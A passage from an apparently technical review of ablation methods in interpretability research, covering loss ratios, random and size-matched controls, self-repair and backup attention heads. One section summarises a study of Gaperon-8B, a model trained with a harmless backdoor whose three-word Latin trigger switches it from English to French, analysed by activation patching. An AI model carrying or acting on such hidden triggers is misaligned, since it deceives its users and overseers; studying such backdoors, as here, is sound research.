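| 16-bit addition | 7.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0312 | 0.0312 | 41 million |
| 32-bit addition | 1.46 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0302 | 0.0302 | 207 million |
| 64-bit addition | 8.01 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0463 | 0.0463 | 58 million |
| 16-bit multiplication | 0.0121 | 0.0662 | 0.0541 | 5.5 |

The gaps for 16-bit and 32-bit addition are almost equal, but the ratios differ fivefold. This difference comes entirely from the intact losses, which are both effectively zero. If every prediction were equally confident, a loss of 7.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ would mean that the right bit led the wrong one by 21.0 logits, and a loss of 1.46 × 10⁻¹⁰ would mean a lead of 22.6. The larger lead may only reflect longer training. Rounding may matter too. In single-precision arithmetic, a loss below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ on one prediction usually comes out as exactly zero, so an average this small could depend on a handful of predictions.

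Ratios can also rank tasks in the wrong order. The gap is larger for 64-bit addition than for 32-bit addition, but the 64-bit ratio is less than a third of the 32-bit ratio. Multiplication has the largest gap of the four tasks but by far the smallest ratio, because the intact model still made errors on it.

A fraction avoids this if the reference is well above the intact loss. Tossing a coin for every bit gives a loss of 0.693 nats, and with that as the reference, the fractions for the three additions are 4.5%, 4.4% and 6.7%. Deleting another feature in the study, the next bit of the first number, raised the loss for 32-bit addition to 0.789 nats. That is worse than a coin toss, so at least 0.096 nats of the damage must be spoofing. The ratio for this deletion, 5.4 billion, does not show that the loss exceeded the coin-toss level.

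But a fraction becomes unstable as well if the reference is close to the intact value. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied Gaperon-8B, a model trained with a harmless backdoor: a three-word Latin phrase makes it switch from English to French. They scored outputs by a logit difference, the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. They corrupted the phrase, restored one component's original activation at a time, and calculated the recovery as

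(restored score − corrupted score) / (intact score − corrupted score)

With the phrase in place, the intact score was about 5.5 and the corrupted score about −0.9, so the denominator was 6.4. As a control, Kulumba and colleagues repeated the experiment with the phrase's nine tokens in random order, which rarely triggers the switch. The intact and corrupted scores then both lay between about −1.01 and −0.76, so the denominator was roughly 0.25. A chance fluctuation of 0.1 logits would therefore appear as a recovery of 1.6% in the main experiment and 40% in the control. For the control, they instead plotted the logit difference in absolute units, and it stayed flat across layers.

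They also tested whether their results depended on how they corrupted the phrase. Their default was random noise, but it made the model produce gibberish in 6 of 10 test cases. Replacing the phrase with common English words gave a lower corrupted score, about −2.4. The two methods gave recoveries within about 3 percentage points of each other for activations restored at layers 7, 15 and 31, but at layer 3 recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with common words.

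The denominator changed far too little to explain that difference. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the difference to the noise, which had damaged the surrounding positions so badly that later heads could not use the restored activation. In this kind of experiment, the corrupted run supplies the reference score, and the restored component also has to work within it, so changing that run affects both the numerator and the denominator.

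### Scoring against the model's own predictions

Against the intact model's own predictions, the intact loss is zero, so the ratio to it doesn't exist and the fraction becomes one KL divergence divided by another. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives the corresponding score for sparse autoencoders as

(KL_zero − KL_reconstruction) / KL_zero

where both divergences are from the intact model's predictions.

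Measuring the gaps against the model's own predictions instead of the labels also changes the percentages. In the two-value example, the gaps become 0.328 nats for mean knockout, 0.762 for scrambling and 2.637 for zero knockout. Each is 0.238 nats smaller than the gap against the labels, because the model is less certain than the labels justify. Subtracting the same amount from every gap lowers the mean knockout gap from 57% to 43% of the scrambling gap, and from 20% to 12% of the zero knockout gap.

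*C²R* (2026) measures loss recovered against labels and interprets a score of 1 or more as full recovery, since the loss with the reconstruction is then no higher than the intact model's loss. But such a score doesn't show that the reconstruction preserved the model's behaviour, because individual predictions can change a great deal while the average loss stays the same. If the loss is measured against the model's own predictions instead, the score can reach 1 only if every prediction stays the same.

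Li and Janson give a related reason for avoiding labels when searching for circuits. A model may perform worse on one task because this allows it to perform better on others. A search for the parts that best predict the labels would then exclude mechanisms that lower performance on this task, even though they contribute to the model's actual output.

They also point out that using the intact model's output as the reference, rather than the label, lets a researcher estimate the average from fewer examples. In ordinary text, each context usually appears once, with one continuation, so the label is a single draw from all the words that could have followed. The intact model's output gives a probability for every word.

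### Averaging over tokens

Most features matter on only a small share of tokens. If removing a feature raises the loss by g nats on a share f of tokens and doesn't affect the rest, the average loss over all tokens rises by f × g. An increase of 3 nats on 1% of tokens raises the average by 0.03 nats.

Suppose the two-value task makes up 1% of a text, and the component has no effect on the other 99%, where the model's loss is 3 nats. Averaged over the whole text, the gap from mean knockout falls from 0.566 to 0.0057 nats, and the ratio falls from 5.5 to 1.002. The effect on the fraction depends on the reference:

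- If the reference is zero knockout of the same component, it also changes the loss on only 1% of tokens. The numerator and denominator shrink together, and the fraction stays at 20%.
- If the reference is an uninformed guess on every token, the denominator includes everything the model knows about the text. With a cost of 7 nats for guessing each of the other tokens, the fraction falls from 100% to 0.14%.

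The usual sparse-autoencoder score uses a reference of the second kind, because zeroing the residual stream damages every prediction. If zeroing it raises the loss by 10 nats per token, an autoencoder that removed the 3-nat feature entirely but preserved everything else would score 99.7%.

Averages can also conceal effects of opposite sign. *Copy Suppression* (2023) tested an explanation of what one attention head in GPT-2-small does. The test compared mean knockout with an intervention that preserved only the behaviour the explanation describes, and measured how much of the knockout's effect disappeared. The explanation recovered 82% of the average change in loss but 45% of the average absolute change, where harm on one token can't cancel a benefit on another. On the percentile of tokens whose loss changed most, the absolute measure gave 73.3%, so the explanation worked better where the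 head had the largest effect.

Measuring loss only on the tokens where a feature is active avoids dilution, but the researcher has to select those tokens without looking at the outcome. Choosing the tokens where the loss rose most would produce a large gap for almost any intervention, including deleting a random direction. It is safer to select tokens by the feature's value in the intact model and to report what share of the text they make up. Multiplying the gap on those tokens by their share gives their contribution to the overall average.

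### What a reader needs to know

A reader who has the intact loss, the loss after the intervention and the reference loss, all in nats, can calculate every form of relative loss, but can't recover those losses from a percentage alone. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* describes its test in detail. The test uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens that the autoencoder had not trained on, averages the loss over all tokens except padding, and inserts the zeros and the reconstructions at the same layer. A score of 0.98 from this test still can't be converted to nats without the intact and zero-knockout losses.

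Besides the three losses, a report should give:

- the procedure behind the reference, including the component and layer if it comes from another intervention
- the target, either the true labels or the intact model's predictions
- the tokens included in the average, the rule for choosing them and their share of the text
- the sampling error of the gap, and of the denominator if it is small
- whether the researcher averaged before dividing or divided before averaging

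The last choice can matter more than the others. Suppose an intervention raises the loss by 0.1 nats on each of two prompts, from 0.001 to 0.101 on the first and from 1 to 1.1 on the second. Dividing the average loss after the intervention by the average intact loss gives a ratio of 1.2. Calculating a ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives 51, nearly all of it from the first prompt, where the intact loss was close to zero.

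## Comparing the damage with random and size-matched changes

Adding noise to the residual stream can raise a model's loss even though it removes nothing. So a loss gap depends on what the researcher removed, how far the intervention moved the activations, and how sensitive the model is at that point. To separate these influences, researchers make a second change that has no particular meaning and compare the damage. The table lists the common controls from the loosest to the strictest.

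| Control | What it matches | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Random component | The number of units removed | Their size and their place in the model |
| Random direction or subspace | The layer and the number of dimensions | How much of the activation lies in those dimensions |
| Variance-matched random direction | Also the variance removed | The size of the change on each input |
| Size-matched null | The place and the size of the change on every input | The direction of the change |

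### Random components

*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) linked a set of neurons to each of 16 concepts, removed each set, and compared the rise in loss with the rise from removing random sets of the same size. At the end of training, 8 of the 16 linked sets did more damage than every one of 320 random sets. A set no different from the random ones would have a 0.3% chance of doing the most damage of all 321. Multiplying by 16 to correct for testing 16 concepts gives just under 5%. With fewer than 320 random sets, no concept could have had a corrected figure below 5%.

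Changing a random set of neurons can also do serious harm. A few of the random sets contained neurons that the model relied on heavily, and the spread of the random results kept growing as the researchers drew more sets. They therefore reported the damage in nats above the random average instead of dividing it by the spread.

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) shows how much a few random trials can affect the average. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that combines attention layers with linear ones, removing random layers led to an average perplexity about 66 times as high as removing the same number of attention layers. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so the worst trials dominate its average, and some of the random trials removed critical early layers. The high ratio may therefore be due more to the loss of those early layers than to the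 role of attention.

Changing the same number of neurons doesn't ensure that the changes are the same size. *Calibrated concept profiles* found a smaller effect when it left out neurons that were large only because of their position, and noted that "ablation rewards size".

### Why a random direction is a weak control

When researchers delete a direction, they usually compare the effect with that of deleting a random direction at the same layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this for a direction linked to responses that go off track. Deleting it reduced the number of such responses from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one split of the data and from 23 to 5 in another. Deleting a random direction "of equal norm" left 19 and 23 such responses, respectively. But both directions are unit vectors, so equal norm doesn't mean the two deletions removed equal amounts.

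The amount removed by deleting a direction depends on how much the activations vary along it. If the activations have d coordinates, the variances along any d mutually orthogonal directions add up to the total variance. A random direction therefore contains 1/d of the total on average, and a random k-dimensional subspace contains k/d.

GPT-2-small has 768 coordinates, so a random direction holds about 0.13% of the variance. A direction that holds 5% has 38 times as much. If the loss gap grew with the square of the change and the model were equally sensitive in every direction, deleting this direction would do 38 times as much damage as deleting a random one, whatever it represented. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, the ratio would be 205. Deleting Oskin's function/content direction did 148 times as much damage as deleting a random one, and part of that difference may be due to how much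 variance the direction holds.

Directions found with a probe often hold far more variance than random ones. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) measured this in five sets of activations. The learned directions held 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance, while random directions averaged 0.049% to 0.259%. Each learned direction held more than any of the 500 random ones.

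Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, deleted directions for 17 concepts in 29 language models. Deleting a concept's direction reduced the separation between texts with and without the concept by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. Henry points out that the random figure is at the 1/d level expected by chance, where d is the model's width. The ratio between the two figures therefore grows with width, and Henry does not treat it as an effect size. The separation score is based on the distance between the two groups' average activations, and Henry's direction runs between those averages, so some of the 66.3% is probably built into the measure.

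A probe's direction can also hold too little variance for deleting it to be a useful test. Jiang (2026) explains in *Refit the Probe* that researchers often rescale every coordinate to the same spread before training a probe, and that converting the probe's direction back to the original scale gives extra weight to coordinates that barely vary. In a pretrained Mamba model (a type of sequence model that updates a running state instead of using attention), the probe's direction on one task held no more variance than a random direction. Deleting it lowered accuracy by 0.02%, but with so little variance to remove, this is almost no evidence about whether the model used the direction. Jiang disregards a single-direction result if the activations' squared projection onto the probe's direction is less than three times that for a random direction.

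Another common control is to train the probe on shuffled labels and delete the direction it finds. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, deleting that direction left the original probe's performance largely unchanged. This control repeats the fitting procedure but doesn't match the amount of variance removed. An ordinary least-squares fit to random labels even tends towards directions in which the activations vary little, because a large weight there barely increases the fitting error.

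### Matching dimensions, variance and size

When a deletion removes many directions, the number removed affects the damage. Elazar and colleagues compared each removal with the removal of an equal number of random directions. If the random removal did less damage, they concluded that the real one had taken out directions important for the main task. INLP failed this test for dependency types and fine parts of speech, but Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that LEACE and mean projection passed it for all three properties they studied.

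A random comparison needs more than one draw, however. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) kept only a few random directions of a representation and found that performance with three could match the original model's or fall far below it. With a single draw, a researcher could wrongly dismiss a feature by chance.

Jiang compared erasing a target subspace with INLP to erasing random subspaces of the same dimension in pretrained models. Erasing the target lowered relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89 in two of the models, while erasing random subspaces lowered it by less than 0.03. The number of dimensions still has to match, because in small models with 128 coordinates, erasing random subspaces began to do noticeable damage beyond 32 dimensions, which hold a quarter of the variance on average.

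For single directions, Jiang also drew random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. Deleting these lowered relative accuracy by at most 0.004 in any of 32 combinations of model, layer and task. In a transformer trained to track the nesting depth of brackets, deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by almost a third, a difference that variance alone can't explain.

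Researchers who remove sparse-autoencoder features can match the size of the change directly. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random features to its control set one at a time until their combined contribution to the residual stream is nearly as long as that of the features under test. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared features that stand for one token with random features of similar magnitude at the same positions in Gemma-2-2B. Removing the single-token features lowered the logit of their token, while removing the random ones had almost no effect. But the test measured only the logit of the token that the feature stood for. Removing a random feature of any size might change other predictions without affecting that logit, so matching the size doesn't make the comparison fair.

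### Deleting the character count

A researcher can also check whether a deletion harms only the predictions it should. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters are already on the current line.

Gurnee and colleagues stripped the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They averaged the activations after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. These 150 averages lay close to a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance.

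They then zeroed the activations' projection onto the top k of these dimensions at a single early layer, and compared the result with zeroing a random k-dimensional subspace. Deleting the character-count subspace had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a newline. Deleting a second subspace, for the number of characters left on the line, gave the same pattern.

The random subspace is a weak control here because it probably held much less variance than the deleted one. The difference in damage between newlines and other tokens is more convincing. If the deletion had caused damage only because the change was too large, it should have harmed other predictions too. Newline predictions might still be unusually fragile, though, since they depend on an exact calculation.

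Another experiment makes that explanation less likely. Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different count:

a' = a − μ_true + μ_new

Writing in a different count changed whether the model broke the line, even when only the six-dimensional part was changed. The outcome depended on which count was written in, and general damage would not produce that dependence.

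They also caution that a subspace found this way may hold other features. They consider this less of a problem for character counts, because that subspace is active on most tokens, which leaves less room for other features to share it.

### A random baseline that resembles real activations

In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation in GPT-2-small with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. The size of the change therefore could not explain the difference. Gurnee called the reconstruction errors pathological.

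Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that sparse autoencoder reconstruction errors seemed unusually damaging mostly because of the random baseline they were compared with. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, but the baseline chose all directions with equal probability. Lee and Heimersheim instead drew two artificial activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, and used the difference between them as the direction. This direction tends to lie where real activations vary most.

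At equal distances, these directions changed the predictions much more than uniformly random ones did, and about as much as the reconstruction errors. At layer 6, the match was close for most of the autoencoders tested. At other layers, the errors sometimes did more damage than these directions and sometimes less, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why. Differences between two real activations gave similar results.

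The new baseline also weakens a favourable finding about autoencoders. Pushing activations along an autoencoder's feature directions always changed the output more than pushing them in uniformly random directions, which seemed to show that the features were special to the model. Compared with the new baseline, some feature directions had larger effects and some had smaller ones, depending on the type of autoencoder and how many features it used per input. Directions from autoencoders that used fewer features had larger effects. In a longer write-up of the same experiments, Daniel (2024) suggests that these directions may simply line up better with the high-variance directions.

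Lee and Heimersheim also corrected an earlier baseline that had moved each activation x towards another random activation y. That move, along y − x, removes part of x as well as adding part of y. It did more damage than an equally large move along the difference between two unrelated activations. A mean knockout also subtracts the original value. Comparing the knockout with an equally large change that doesn't subtract that value tests whether losing the value matters.

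### Size-matched nulls in MambaVision

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, made this comparison in image classifiers. They tested three sizes (T, S and B) of MambaVision, which combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They also tested two transformers without Mamba blocks: DeiT-Small, which keeps the same resolution throughout, and Swin-T, which lowers the resolution in stages, as MambaVision does.

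For each block, they replaced the output x with its average x̄ over 256 images. This mean knockout adds Δ = x̄ − x to the residual stream. They compared it with two size-matched nulls:

- The shuffled null adds Δ with its coordinates, called channels, in a different order. The order is fixed for all images and tokens.
- The sign-flip null adds Δ after reversing the sign of about half its channels, again with a fixed choice.

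For example, if a block's output is x = (5, 1, 0) and its mean output is x̄ = (2, 1, 1), then the knockout changes x by Δ = x̄ − x = (−3, 0, 1). The result is (2, 1, 1) on every input. Shuffling Δ to (1, −3, 0) instead produces (6, −2, 0), and reversing the sign of Δ's first entry produces (8, 1, 1). All three changes have length √10. The shuffled and sign-reversed changes add interference to x but don't remove x, so some of the block's information may survive.

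The content effect C is the number of percentage points by which the knockout lowers accuracy more than the null:

C = 100 × average of (null correct − knockout correct)

Each term in the brackets is 1 if the model classifies the image correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Kousar and Zia averaged the null term over ten shuffles.

| Model | Average damage per block | Pooled C | Highest C of any block | Lowest C of any block | Content share R |
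|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | −0.016 | +0.190 | −0.163 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | −0.010 | +0.245 | −0.325 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | +0.037 | +0.135 | −0.011 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | +0.071 | +1.007 | −1.250 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | −0.108 | +4.222 | −8.749 | 0.91 |

In MambaVision-T, the pooled C had a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016 points, well inside the ±0.10 range that Kousar and Zia had chosen as negligible. The sign-flip null gave nearly the same result. Knocking out the first attention block did the most damage, lowering accuracy by 1.13 points, so in an ordinary ablation study it would rank as the most important block. But the shuffled null at the same place lowered accuracy by 1.29 points and the sign-flip null by 1.35, so the ranking gives no evidence about what that block computes.

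The damage depended heavily on where the change was made. Changes of about 19% of the stream's length lowered the score by 0.58 points at one attention block and by 0.08 at one Mamba block. The Mamba blocks come first in each stage of MambaVision, so the study can't separate the effect of block type from that of depth.

A pooled C near zero is weak evidence by itself, because positive and negative effects cancel. DeiT-Small's pooled C is only −0.108, although its layers range from −8.7 to +4.2. No single block in MambaVision-T had an effect above 0.2 points in either direction, which is stronger evidence than a pooled value near zero.

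### Scaling the effect by the damage

A block that costs 0.1 points can hardly have a content effect of 1 point, so small values of C are easier to obtain in MambaVision. Kousar and Zia therefore also calculated a content share:

R = √( Σ max(C_b² − v_b, 0) / Σ d_b² )

Here d_b is the accuracy lost by knocking out block b, v_b is the sampling variance of C_b, and the sums run over all blocks. Subtracting v_b stops noise from counting as an effect. An R of 0 means the nulls do as much damage as the knockout for every block. MambaVision-T's R is similar to Swin-T's and far below DeiT-Small's, so its blocks are unusual mainly in how little damage removing them does.

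One weakness of R is that squaring C discards its sign, so a gap between the knockout and the null raises R equally whichever does more damage. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the knockout did 1.4 points of damage and the shuffled null did 10.1, possibly because shuffling moved large values into channels that are normally small. That layer accounts for about three-quarters of the sum of C_b², and without it R falls from 0.91 to about 0.46. The next layer is better evidence that the test can detect content, because the knockout did 9.7 points of damage and the null did 5.4.

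The results also depend on the metric. Almost every block in MambaVision-T differed from its nulls in the log-probability of the right class, by up to 0.10 nats. Knocking out the last attention block hurt accuracy more than the null did, but hurt log-probability less. The differences nearly vanished when Kousar and Zia measured how highly the model ranked the right class, so they attribute the differences to changes in confidence. The intact model is right 82% of the time, but its average confidence is 61%. An intervention that makes it more confident can therefore lower the loss while causing more errors.

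Kousar and Zia also scrambled each of the 12 blocks. Scrambling ranked the blocks almost exactly as knockout did, with a correlation of 0.96, but did an average of 0.18 points more damage, about 1.5 times as much as knockout. Scrambling makes a change √2 times as large as knockout does, so the size of the change may account for most of the extra damage. Because scrambling is not a size-matched null, it supports the ranking but not the claim that C is negligible.

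The number of shuffles also affects the estimate. The first block of Swin-T appeared to have a content effect of 1.65 points with one shuffle, but the estimate fell to 0.32 with ten.

The study covers only image classifiers and one family of hybrid models. Each size of MambaVision has one released checkpoint, so Kousar and Zia couldn't test whether another training run would give the same results. They set the ±0.10 margin after a pilot with one shuffle per block but before the main runs. They defended it by showing that different shuffles of the same block vary by about that much. The nulls also don't match the direction of the change. If later layers are more sensitive to changes in high-variance directions, C will count that sensitivity as content.

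### Removing whole groups

The effect of the blocks' content became clear when Kousar and Zia removed many blocks at once. Knocking out all six attention blocks in MambaVision-T lowered the score by 20.6 points, 7.0 times the sum of the six separate losses. Knocking out all six Mamba blocks lowered it by 3.9 points, 3.7 times the sum of their separate losses. Across the three model sizes, the ratio of the joint loss to the summed losses ranged from 3.7 to 8.4.

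A fair null for a group must preserve how the changes combine. Six changes of length 1 add up to length 6 if they point the same way, but only √6 ≈ 2.4 if they are orthogonal. Shuffling each block in a different order destroys any alignment between the changes, so Kousar and Zia also ran a null that shuffled every block in a stage in the same order.

| Group in MambaVision-T | Knockout | Null, separate orders | Null, shared order |
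|---|---|---|---|
| All Mamba blocks | 3.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| All attention blocks | 20.6 | 4.2 | 7.8 |

The shared order made the null more harmful, but the knockouts still did 2.1 and 12.8 points more damage. For pairs of blocks, alignment explained most of the extra damage. Of the four pairs with the strongest interactions, only one, the first two attention blocks, did significantly more damage when knocked out than its aligned null, by 0.84 points.

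## What it means when a removal does no harm

If a removal leaves the loss unchanged, the obvious conclusion is that the component doesn't matter. In one sense this only restates the measurement: the model predicts these inputs as well without the component as with it. But researchers usually want to know whether the component helps to produce the intact model's answers. They reason that removing a helpful component would have raised the loss, which assumes four things:

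- No other component already carries the same information. If one does, the component is redundant.
- Later components do not make up for the removal by changing their own output. If they do, the model shows self-repair.
- A flat average means little change on each input. If gains on some inputs balance harm on others, the effects cancel.
- The test inputs include cases on which the component does its work. If they don't, the test says nothing about those cases.

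### Redundancy

Wang and colleagues describe a model that runs two identical, separate circuits and combines their results with an OR, so either circuit alone gives the right answer. Removing one circuit does not change the answer, although the intact model uses both. For the same reason, knocking out one copy in the two-copy example does not raise the loss.

Wang and colleagues doubt that training produces perfectly redundant parts, but they think redundancy is more likely when researchers study only a narrow range of a model's behavior. Two heads with different roles in general text may do the same thing on one kind of prompt.

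### Direct effect and total effect

A redundant component's twin keeps the output it had before the removal. In self-repair, a later component changes its output because the earlier one is gone. To separate the two cases, a researcher needs to measure an effect in two ways, which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define as follows:

- The direct effect is the change in the model's output when the researcher replaces one component's value and holds every other component at its value from the intact run.
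- The total effect is the change when the later components recompute their values as usual.

A loss gap measures the total effect, because the rest of the model runs normally after the intervention. It therefore already includes any repair.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) calculates self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but scrambling the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. If the logit had instead fallen by 0.8, later components would have performed worse without the head.

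McGrath and colleagues found that removing early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because early layers influence the output through later ones. The direct effect is therefore not generally a better measure of importance than the total effect. A researcher needs both to tell a component that contributes little from one the model can replace.

### How researchers found self-repair

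Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair when they knocked out all three Name Mover Heads, the heads that copy the right name to the output in the indirect-object task. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then traced which heads now affected the output directly, and called the eight strongest Backup Name Mover Heads. Before the knockout, four of these had closely resembled the Name Movers, while the others behaved differently, including two that copied both names equally. Wang and colleagues suspected that training with dropout had made the model able to cope with missing parts.

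McGrath and colleagues found the same effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, scrambled one layer at a time using values from 15 other prompts, and recorded how each later layer's direct effect on the most likely token changed. When they scrambled attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. They called this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the same token's logit, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, although dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2-small.

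Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda scrambled single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. Many later heads showed partial repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, the logit for the correct next token rose after the removal.

Rushing and Nanda think partial repair is a limited problem for finding circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large reduction in their measured effects usually leaves them near the top of the ranking. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be wrongly included or left out.

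### Causes of self-repair

Some of the repair comes from normalization, with no component taking over anything. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the factor falls to S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. Rushing and Nanda write the result for a head with no later layers to respond to it as

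change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the stream enough that S/S′ = 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

The size of this rescaling depends on the intervention. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the normalization factor fell on 91% of tokens after scrambling, 99% after mean knockout and 100% after zero knockout. Across many layers and several models, normalization made up about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure Rushing and Nanda treat as rough. They suggest avoiding zero knockout, or holding the normalization factor at its value in the intact model.

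Another cause is erasure, in which a later component subtracts part of what an earlier one wrote. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. No backup component is involved, and the total effect of 0.3 correctly measures the head's net contribution.

Rushing and Nanda found that when an attention head is removed, a few neurons often do much of the compensating. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the direct effect lost by removing one head, on over 40% of the tokens they examined. Different neurons compensate on different prompts, so they are hard to identify in advance.

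Erasure also happens on a large scale when nobody intervenes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what each layer adds to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of the seven model families tested, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's contribution tended to point partly in the opposite direction to the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2. If two contributions have the same length, the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one.

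Patrawala and colleagues also report that a layer corrects more strongly when the previous layer writes more strongly. Removing a layer should therefore weaken the next layer's correction, and so do less damage than the removed layer's output would suggest. But they did not find this pattern in GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues had discovered backup heads, so it can't explain every case of self-repair.

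Rushing and Nanda also suggest a more speculative explanation. An early component may signal in the residual stream that a task needs doing, and the first head able to do it may then write that the task is complete. If a researcher removes that head, the original signal remains and a later head responds to it. As evidence, they report that the backup heads start copying names when given the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. But heads that handle basic operations, such as marking each token with the one before it, don't seem to have backups.

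### Conditional co-ablation

An ordinary knockout can't detect a backup that has no effect until another component fails. Let q be 1 while the primary heads are present and 0 after their removal, let a be the backup's output, normally 1, and suppose the right answer's logit is proportional to q + (1 − q)a. While q is 1, changing a has no effect, so the backup looks like an unused component. Removing the primary heads sets q to 0, and the logit then depends entirely on a.

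Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a study from July 2026, therefore test each candidate head twice:

1. Remove the candidate from the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove the known primary heads together, and take the resulting output as a new starting point.
3. Remove the candidate as well, and measure how much the output changes from that starting point.
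4. Subtract the first change from the second, and rank the candidates by the difference.

A change is measured by the variance of the logit shifts across all tokens, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. The subtraction matters because a head that is important in both conditions is not a backup.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2-small with the three Name Movers as the primary heads. The Name Movers directly contributed 2.52 to the logit difference, but removing them lowered the difference by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight documented backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. That of the other 133 heads together rose slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39. The documented backups therefore account for about half of the compensation from heads. Some of the rest may come from the Negative Name Mover Heads, if they lower the right name's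 logit less once the Name Movers no longer raise it.

The ranking placed a randomly chosen documented backup above a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.941 (the AUC). Ranking heads by their effect in the intact model gave an AUC of 0.603, and ranking them by their effect after the removal of the primary heads, without the subtraction, gave 0.758. Removing other sets of three heads that matched the Name Movers in depth and effect size gave about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

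The ranking also held when Gong and colleagues changed the replacement value:

| Replacement value | AUC, single removals | AUC, conditional co-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| A value from a random prompt and position | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| A random value with matching mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

They drew each random value once per head and kept it fixed, so all four rules are knockouts with different constants. None of them tests scrambling with a new donor for every input.

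Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the Name Movers, so a method that does the same has an advantage in finding them. To check this, Gong and colleagues built another reference set from five heads that looked like inactive name movers in the intact model. The method recovered these with an AUC of 0.983. Holding the normalization factors fixed raised the AUC for the documented backups to 0.983 as well, so rescaling had not produced the result.

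### Why the largest damage misled

One possible way to identify backups is to remove the primary heads and look for the further intervention that does the most damage. Gong and colleagues tested this by choosing eight heads with each of several methods. In one test, they removed the primary heads and froze the chosen heads at their outputs from the intact model, which stopped those heads from compensating. In another, they removed the chosen heads along with the primary heads and compared the effect with that of removing the documented backups.

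| How the eight heads were chosen | Documented backups among them | Further drop in logit difference when frozen | Distance from the documented knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 8 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 4 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Outputs that vary in size with the primary heads' | 3 | 1.97 | 1.79 |
| Gradient estimate of importance in the intact model | 0 | 1.36 | 2.70 |
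| At random | 0.25 on average | 0.27 | 1.24 |

The distance is the difference between the two knockouts' logit differences on each prompt, averaged over all prompts. The gradient method found none of the documented backups. Removing the heads it chose along with the primary heads cut accuracy to 18%, while removing the documented backups along with the primary heads left it at 71%. The task needed the heads it chose for other reasons, so a researcher looking for the largest drop would have chosen them and missed the backups.

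Conditional co-ablation came closer to the documented knockout than any other method in the table, but its distance of 0.99 is not far below the 1.24 for random heads. Only four of its top eight heads were documented backups. The other four may be real backups that Wang and colleagues didn't list, since freezing all eight did more harm than freezing the documented ones.

Evidence from other cases is weaker. Across four kinds of primary head in GPT-2-small, the method's scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair each head did. In each of eight other models, removing the heads it chose did more damage than removing random heads, but the gradient method did about as well on average. That comparison also scored the methods by damage, which had been a poor guide in the indirect-object task. No other model has a documented set of backups to check against.

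### Removing sets of components

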